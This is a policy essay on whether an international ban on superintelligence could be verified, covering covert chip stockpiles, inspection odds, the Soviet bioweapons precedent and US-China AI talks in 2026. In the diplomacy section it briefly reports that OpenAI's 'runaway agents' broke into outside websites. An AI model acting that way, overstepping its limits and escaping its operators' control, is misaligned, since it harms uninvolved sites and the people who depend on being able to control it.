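- Access-dependent methods need the suspected country's approval. They are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
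- Hardware-dependent methods need rules about the chips themselves, so that chips report their location or what they are doing.

The paper also describes how a country might evade each method. A verifier looking for a secret state programme has to begin with national technical means, because a cheating government will try to refuse inspections or stage what inspectors see.

### Visiting a suspected site

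A satellite image rarely proves what is inside a building, so inspectors have to visit. As an invented example, suppose a country has 5,000 factories that use about 7 megawatts each, and one of them is a secret data centre. Suppose also that analysts' screening would flag a secret data centre 90% of the time and an innocent factory 2% of the time. The analysts would then have about 100 false leads, and any flagged building would have less than a 1% chance of being the data centre. Visiting every flagged building would still find the data centre 90% of the time, but only 30% of the time if a good disguise cut the chance of flagging it to 30%. A country may therefore have to accept many inspections of innocent sites.

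MIRI's draft allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. It also sets deadlines of hours and days for resolving suspicions, which Scher and colleagues hope are short enough that a worried government will wait for a ruling before acting alone.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is slower, giving a country that receives a challenge inspection up to 108 hours from the inspectors' arrival to let them into the site. A well-organised crew could remove 10,000 chips in that time by carrying out about 12 servers an hour. Removing 500,000 chips would mean carrying out nearly 600 servers an hour, and satellites could photograph the lorries taking them away.

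Moving the chips also wouldn't remove the transformers, pipes and cooling units. Inspectors who found an empty hall with several megawatts of cooling would have good reason to be suspicious, but they couldn't prove that it had held AI chips. By then, the government might have restarted the programme elsewhere.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets the host country cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the inspection. This would work well for AI, because inspectors can recognise a large data centre by its power supply and cooling without reading any documents. A government could therefore open a military site without revealing much about its weapons. If the United States or China vetoed a visit to its own territory, other countries would treat the refusal as a warning sign, though an ambiguous one, since governments also refuse visits to protect ordinary military secrets.

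### Plan A's covert project

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* considers how far a covert project would get if nobody stopped it. In one branch of Plan A, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents. In this scenario, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research and development.

One reader calculated that the covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, more than ten years after the slowdown began, whereas an open race would have taken about a year. The team replied that computing power largely determines the speed of progress, and the project has very little.

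Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, which gives a similar result. A project with 0.5% of the chips used for AI research would work at about 7% of full speed, so a year's progress would take about 14 years.

Plan A also estimates how many chips China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation, if China started a year before the deal and the United States competently carried out the plan's policies. The 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. If the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate at the time of writing was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects the project.

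| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of the chips used for AI research | Years needed for one year of open research |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.2% | 22 |
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 14 |
| 1.5 million | 1.5% | 8 |
| 2.8 million | 2.8% | 6 |

The last column applies Gan's assumption to Plan A's chip numbers and leaves out any new methods the covert project copies from others. Copying is a major uncertainty because Plan A makes all AI research public, so a covert project could use every discovery without repeating the experiments behind it. The plan tries to limit this by getting most of its progress from larger training runs, which a project with few chips can't imitate, and by slowing the search for better algorithms. Plan A says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

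They think other countries would very likely detect a project of 500,000 chips. They also expect to be very confident by 2040 that none exists, because they assume engineers will have developed reliable lie detectors and ways to check AI work without exposing secrets. A ban that began in 2026 would have neither technology.

MIRI's ban would stop researchers from publishing new methods, so a covert project would have less to copy. But it would also stop legal AI research from advancing, so even a slow covert project could eventually overtake everyone else.

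One of Plan A's authors argued that 100,000 hidden chips wouldn't give a country much of an advantage under Plan A, but might under a stricter ban that dismantles the chip industry, because the rest of the world would have given up advanced computing. After ten years of research, a secret project with those chips could have made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. Someone who favours dismantling the industry replied that most of the chips would probably break after about five years of use. They also put the chance that spies would find the project at more than 70%, and argued that governments willing to destroy their own chip factories would probably bomb it.

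Inspectors could spread dangerous knowledge. One proposal in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement was to station Chinese officials and researchers in American AI labs and Americans in Chinese ones. A critic pointed out that if one of those labs discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would learn it and each could use it in secret. MIRI's draft carries some of the same risk because inspectors would read training code, though they should see fewer discoveries under the ban.

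### How many people would know

A hidden data centre needs people besides the few hundred researchers who might design the AI. Scher and colleagues list operators, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers among those who could reveal it. The builders may also realise what they are building without being told.

Repairs would repeatedly risk revealing a secret site. If training were interrupted as often per chip as in Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a site with 10,000 chips would have about five interruptions a day, and one with 500,000 would have nearly 240. Some would be software faults that engineers could fix remotely, but someone would have to be on site to replace broken parts.

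A government can limit what each person knows. Researchers could work from an ordinary office without learning where the chips are, and technicians could maintain the machines without learning what they compute. A technician might still recognise an undeclared AI cluster, but a researcher might believe the computers were on the register.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a state can keep such a secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards expanded its weapons research, using as cover Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made drugs and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

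In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts disagreed about the cause for more than a decade.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention came into force. He described a much larger programme than Western governments had suspected. British and American officials visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts restricted what they could see and denied that the work was for weapons. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Later that year Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States and revealed much more about it.

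If the programme had an average of 30,000 staff over those 14 years, they did about 420,000 person-years of work before its first senior defector reached the West. At that rate, an AI project with 1,000 staff would have about a 0.2% chance of a comparable defection each year, and one with 10,000 staff about 2%. The calculation is crude, because it counts only one kind of leak and assumes that everyone had the same chance to defect. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a large workforce can't keep a secret.

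A covert AI project would differ from the Soviet bioweapons programme in some important ways. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so nobody had the right to demand a visit to Sverdlovsk after the accident. Vaccine and bioweapons factories use much of the same equipment, whereas a large AI data centre is easy to recognise from inside. Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad, while many AI specialists today have foreign colleagues who might notice if they disappeared from public work. But a government that planned far enough ahead could recruit people without such contacts.

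### Protecting people who talk

Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers because governments would probably adopt the ban only if fear of AI were already widespread. Some people inside a secret project would believe that it might kill everyone, including their families. National leaders could encourage them by describing disclosure as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. Even a carefully compartmentalized project needs many workers, and its managers can't be certain that all of them will stay silent.

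However, a government that considers its project safe can hire people who agree, watch their communications, keep them from travelling and threaten their relatives. Someone who wants to report the project also needs a way to reach foreign inspectors and evidence that will convince them. Rewards do little to persuade a technician who expects to be imprisoned before receiving the money.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes safeguards inside a government-led AI project. Staff would have protected channels for raising concerns, emergency procedures, a formal way to dissent and stronger legal protection for whistleblowers. Managers would also have to report regularly, and whenever the project reached a new level of computing power or showed worrying capabilities. These measures could help officials stop a project that had become too dangerous. They would help foreign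 inspectors only if staff could also report to someone outside the government that was breaking the agreement.

An international agreement could provide such a channel. Inspectors could interview staff in private, and other countries could offer asylum to informants and their families, as MIRI's Scher suggests. A government might keep its most important employees away from the interviews, so inspectors could choose names from old conference lists and company records and ask to meet those people outside the country. Repeated refusals would be a warning sign, though a single one would prove little.

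### Size and starting date

A large secret programme would be hardest to hide if it started after the agreement. Inspectors would arrive at the largest data centres on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips, and aircraft would watch for suspicious movements. To collect 500,000 chips, a government would have to divert them from monitored sites or factories, then build or convert a site that uses hundreds of megawatts. Other countries would have several chances to notice before the first training run.

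| Hidden programme | Started after the agreement | Started before the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 chips | Very likely found before it can train | Probably found, but perhaps after a large training run |
| About 10,000 chips | Chip records offer the best chance of finding it | Could stay hidden for years |
| 1,000 chips or fewer | Could escape, but would progress slowly | Could escape, but would progress slowly |

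These judgements are rough, and the middle row is the most uncertain. If 10^26 FLOP were enough to train a dangerous system, 10,000 chips could finish the run in about four months, and other governments might find the site too late. If training took ten times as much compute, those governments would have years to find it.

If better methods cut the computing power needed tenfold, 1,000 chips could do what now takes 10,000. Satellites and power monitoring would then be of little use for detecting them.

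An early start helps a cheater mainly because nobody yet has to account for chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, more chips have already been smuggled into China than Plan A's covert project has, although the smuggled chips are spread among many buyers. But hiding 500,000 H100-equivalents today would take about 18% of the computing power that ChinaTalk attributes to China, so Chinese AI companies would probably notice the shortage. In Plan A's scenario for 2029, the same number would be only 0.25% of the world's stock.

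The objection is therefore strongest against an agreement that gives governments years of warning before anyone starts counting chips. Scher and colleagues want states to track clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect, and to avoid building covert data centres in the meantime. CNAS (2025) suggested that the United States make intelligence on export-control violations a top priority and set up a joint team of intelligence and trade officials to analyse it. Such a team could start comparing sales records with known data centres now, without China's consent. Chinese agencies could do the same with American data centres, though they would have many more chips to account for.

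## Distrust between the United States and China

An intelligence team can compare sales records with known data centres without the other government's consent. An agreement needs that consent, and critics often say that the United States and China distrust each other too much to make one. That can mean any of three things:

- Each government expects the other to cheat.
- Each fears what foreign inspectors would learn in its data centres.
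- Neither wants to stop developing AI.

A government might reject the ban because it expects the other side to cheat or fears the other side's inspectors, and both are problems of verification. But a government that wants to race would reject the ban even if inspectors could check it perfectly. Public statements don't always show a government's real reason, since one that dislikes an agreement can say it is worried about foreign spies.

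### Verification between rivals

Countries need inspectors mainly when they distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at each other when they signed the START treaty in 1991. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the treaty's first few years, and the two sides shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. Scher and colleagues also assume distrust. They reject voluntary registration of chips partly because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some.

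Distrust therefore doesn't rule out an agreement, but it makes the inspectors' job harder. In the earlier example, a fruitless search lowered an analyst's estimate that a country had a hidden site from 20% to about 4%. After the same search, a more suspicious analyst who started at 50% would still be at about 15%. To get down to 4%, this analyst would need a search that finds about 96% of hidden sites. If each independent check finds 30% of them, that takes nine checks instead of five.

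### When inspections reveal too much

Verification can't always overcome distrust. Arms control is rare even though arms races are expensive for everyone, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspections that are open enough to expose cheating may also reveal a country's weaknesses to a rival, while inspections that protect the country's secrets may be too limited to expose cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

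Iraq shows that the fear of inspections being used for spying can be reasonable. United Nations inspectors spent most of the 1990s looking for Iraq's banned weapons, and American intelligence used their mission to listen in on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed buildings belonging to those services. By then Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons, but it had other secrets to protect from the inspectors.

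The Soviet Union refused inspections in the 1950s partly because they would have shown how few long-range weapons it had. The United States and the Soviet Union made more progress once satellites could count missile launchers from space. Their 1972 agreement limited launchers, but not the number of warheads inside each missile, which satellites couldn't see. Under START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host country could cover them to hide the warheads' design.

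In simplified form, Coe and Vaynman's argument is that an agreement needs a level of access *a* that meets two conditions:

D(a) ≥ D* and L(a) ≤ B

For a deal to work, the United States and China would each have to give inspectors enough access that the chance of catching a cheater is as high as the other side insists on. But the harm a country suffers from what inspectors learn can't be greater than what it gains if both sides show restraint. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

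MIRI's ban makes the first condition hard to meet. In Gan's game, a 32% chance of being caught deters cheating, and restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing. Suppose that a country loses 0.3 in exposed secrets for every ten percentage points of detection. It would lose 0.96 at a 32% chance of detection and still prefer restraint, but at a 95% chance it would lose 2.85, more than restraint is worth to it. The figure of 0.3 is invented, but whatever the figure, the inspected country has to reveal more when the verifier has to be more certain.

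### What a data centre could give away

Missile inspectors mostly learn about objects. A data centre holds information, which an inspector could remember or a monitoring device could copy.

| What the site holds | What inspectors need to know | What the owner fears |
|---|---|---|
| Military and intelligence work | Whether the chips are training a large general-purpose model | Exposure of targets, codebreaking methods and weapons designs |
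| Commercial models | Which models are running and whether anyone is changing them | Theft of the parameters or the training methods |
| User data | Whether the declared jobs are real | Foreign access to medical records, private messages and company files |

Military sites are the hardest to verify. Many have more computing power than 16 H100s for purposes unrelated to AI. Even an inspector who reads no data might learn something from a power meter, since a sudden rise in power use could precede a military operation.

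The register of chips also gives a rival a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, because other countries could more easily disable chips concentrated in a few places if their owner broke the agreement. The owner would see it as the kind of exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe. The added risk is small for the largest data centres, because foreign intelligence services probably know where they are already, but greater for a few hundred chips inside a military base.

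Commercial models are easy to steal because a model is a set of files, and a spy who copies its parameters has the model itself, unlike one who photographs a missile. MIRI's draft forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data out of a training facility, but it can't stop an engineer from remembering a clever method. The method would be less useful under a ban, since nobody could legally use it for a large training run, but it would become valuable if the agreement collapsed.

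People outside government also worry about user data. Inspectors need a customer's input to rerun a declared job, and that input may include a patient's symptoms or a company's source code. The draft requires supervised access to training data, with records of who looked at it and protection against copying. Voters might still object to a rival power's officials having any access to their medical records.

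Inspectors need to know whether a site is training a large model, but not what its permitted work is for or who ordered it. In that respect, the trade-off between verification and secrecy is less severe than it was for missiles. However, most of the technical methods that would reveal only whether a site is training a large model aren't ready. Switching the chips off reveals almost nothing about a site's work, but an army won't switch off computers it relies on.

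### What MIRI's drafters offer

Scher and colleagues included several concessions to national security in their draft, each of which makes the agreement easier to sign but also makes cheating harder to rule out.

| Concession | Why a wary government would want it | Cost in assurance |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China verify in parallel, with their own agencies | Neither has to take an international body's word | They may reach different verdicts and be unable to share the evidence |
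| Inspectors get lighter access at sensitive sites | Military secrets are safer | Checks are weakest where a state could most easily hide a project |
| Each power has a veto | No majority can overrule it | Each can block a challenge inspection of its own territory |
| Officials from a researcher's own country may oversee interviews | They can stop foreign agents from threatening or recruiting the researcher | Few people will report their government in front of its officials |

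Parallel verification suits two powers with large intelligence services, but it leaves other countries dependent on them. Suppose a Chinese official tells American agents about a hidden data centre. Publishing the evidence may expose the official, but without it other governments would have to trust the United States, and many remember that the intelligence it presented about Iraqi weapons in 2003 was wrong. Agencies that share secrets usually forbid the recipient to pass them on without permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that the Coalition Technical Body could adapt this rule.

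Under the draft, sensitive sites would have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. The more chips these sites hold, the more this would weaken assurance. If each country kept 1% of its AI computing power at such sites, the United States would have about 160,000 H100-equivalents there and China about 22,000, based on Epoch AI's figures. If the lighter checks failed completely, the American chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a week, and the Chinese chips in about 53 days.

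Exempting an equal percentage would therefore exempt far more chips in the United States than in China. Negotiators could instead exempt the same number of chips in both countries. With 5,000 chips, either country would need nearly eight months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The draft contains no such limit, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for different sites could weaken the agreement if members thought them unfair.

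The draft also allows chips to carry a feature that lets the Executive Council switch them off remotely if nobody can verify compliance. A security service might find this worse than inspectors. The Council can act only by consensus, which on paper protects each power but also lets a cheater veto the shutdown of its own chips. And if a rival's hackers learned to trigger the feature, they could disable a country's data centres in a crisis.

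Chinese officials have already objected to similar monitoring of chips. American lawmakers had called for location tracking in advanced chips to enforce export rules. China's internet regulator treated such tracking as a security risk, and in July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors.

### Taiwan

Most of the world's AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so inspectors counting new chips have to begin there. But China considers Taiwan part of its territory and would object if Taiwan signed the agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way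 agreement with the agency and the United States.

This precedent addresses Taiwan's legal status better than it addresses who would do the inspecting. The nuclear agency sends international staff, but much of the verification in MIRI's draft depends on American and Chinese officials. Taiwan would be reluctant to admit Chinese officials to factories that Chinese forces might one day try to seize. If only Americans inspected the factories, China would have to rely on American figures for chips that mostly go to American companies. Inspectors from a country acceptable to Taiwan, China and the United States could count the chips instead.

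China has good reason to want a reliable count of the chips the American companies have received. TSMC's delivery records would provide one that the American government couldn't rewrite. Taiwan has less to gain. A production cap would reduce its income and perhaps its protection, since many people there expect other countries to defend the island partly because they need its chips.

A crisis over Taiwan could also end the inspections, even if both powers had kept to the ban. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that the United States should do the right thing on Taiwan, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Wu Xinbo, head of the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University, told the newspaper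 that the Taiwan issue directly affects strategic stability between the two countries.

### Who would give up more

American officials are confident that their country leads. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heads the American side in the AI talks, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks any talks are complicated by China still being close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

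A lead in AI can make a government more willing to discuss AI safety but less willing to stop development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would give up that lead. Under the agreement, American companies would lose the chance to build better models.

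China would lose its chance to catch up, and the ban could hurt its chip industry more than the American one. The draft restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, which would keep Huawei well behind Nvidia. In return, Chinese companies could normally buy foreign chips for monitored data centres. However, the Executive Council would have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines, so the United States could still block such sales. China would get better chips but would still depend on foreign suppliers, which its government has spent years trying to avoid. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence, and attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips.

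Chinese analysts can learn a lot about American data centres from newspapers, planning applications, court cases and reports to investors. American analysts get less from Chinese publications and depend more on satellites, intercepts and informants. If both countries cheated equally, one might expect China to find out sooner.

That advantage mostly concerns commercial sites. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed more than 100,000 people without American newspapers revealing what they were making, although Soviet spies found out. Chinese inspectors would also have to account for about seven times as many chips as American inspectors would. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could take over privately owned chips for public use and compensate the owners, but the owners' lawsuits might easily outlast the 120 days that the draft allows. The Chinese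 government can give its companies orders with less resistance, which would make it easier both to comply quickly and to hide chips.

### Diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither government offered to halt development.

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. A new series began in September 2026, alongside trade negotiations led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the new talks candid, in-depth and constructive. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating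 about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses AI. The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" isn't a negotiation about the superintelligence MIRI wants to ban.

The incident channel became more urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into outside websites. If an agent from one country attacked a hospital in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered it. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls on the two sides to define a serious loss of control and agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. Paul Triolo, an American specialist in Chinese technology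 policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. He also thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, which is a smaller version of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also warned against illusions about their differences. At the Shenzhen meeting nine days later, Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

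Bessent then announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. The written statements released after the talks didn't mention this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that on 20 November Trump added that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

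| What the two sides announced | In a published text? | How either side could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI | Yes | There is little to check |
| A channel for AI incidents | Yes | Each relies on the other to report |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | No | No method announced |
| "Joint guardrails" | No | No method announced |

Nothing in these announcements provides for verification. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding. The two governments haven't announced any chip register, inspections or limits on training.

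The United States and China scheduled the next session of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. The report came out before that date, so it doesn't show whether the session took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said that they expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

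### The dispute over chips

The two governments continued to disagree over chips while they talked about safety. Trump had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. The next day, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper products, which include the H200, to China. Trump then said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but added that China would make its own.

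Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, called the American measures "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as quoted in Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States had to take concrete steps to undo the harm.

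These controls may slow Chinese AI development, but they could also make a later agreement harder to verify. A Chinese company that rents chips abroad leaves records with a foreign operator, and one that buys from Nvidia leaves records with Nvidia. If a company instead uses Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre, nearly all the records are in China. The United States would then know less about the chips it most wanted to count.

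Trump also said he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad. That would rule out Plan A's idea of putting each country's new data centres next to its rival.

### What each government says about slowing down

Trump sounds more cautious about AI than he did in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails. After the Shenzhen summit he said both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times report, also quotes him saying "whoever wins SI wins". In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that might control or stifle the technology.

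Chinese officials talk more about international rules but don't propose a halt either. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and China was willing to keep talking to the United States. In November reporters asked his colleague Mao Ning about an AI declaration the United States had signed with nine other countries. She replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups around it, according to 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). MIRI's coalition, in which two countries hold the vetoes and non-members can't normally buy chips, would be hard to reconcile with either position.

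The claim that neither government wants a halt was correct in November 2026. Chan called even "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" very unlikely for the foreseeable future. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

### Whether fear would create the political will

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop AI development. They reply that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade them. Governments could begin with easy measures that build confidence and make AI development more transparent, then add stricter ones as their concern grew.

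Critics say this assumes the hardest step. Both governments would have to become convinced of the danger at about the same time and stay convinced for decades. A 20-year ban would have to survive five American presidential elections. People who believe in the danger also don't always want to stop. Scher and colleagues themselves quote Sam Altman, who called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, the same year he helped found OpenAI. They also cite Elon Musk, who has said he joined the race because it would go on without him.

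Events in 2026 give MIRI some support. OpenAI's runaway agents helped put AI incidents on the agenda of two presidents, and Trump's position on guardrails changed within two months. In the US Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But a telephone line and a promise of guardrails are much smaller commitments than switching off data centres, so the change is only weak evidence about whether either government would accept a halt.

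Leaders who think as Musk does might stop trying to build superintelligence if they could verify that their rivals had stopped too. Governments that fear superintelligence would also be more willing to expose military secrets to inspectors, because they would have more to gain from mutual restraint. Neither reason to cooperate would apply to a leader who believes that superintelligence is safe and that the first country to build it will win.
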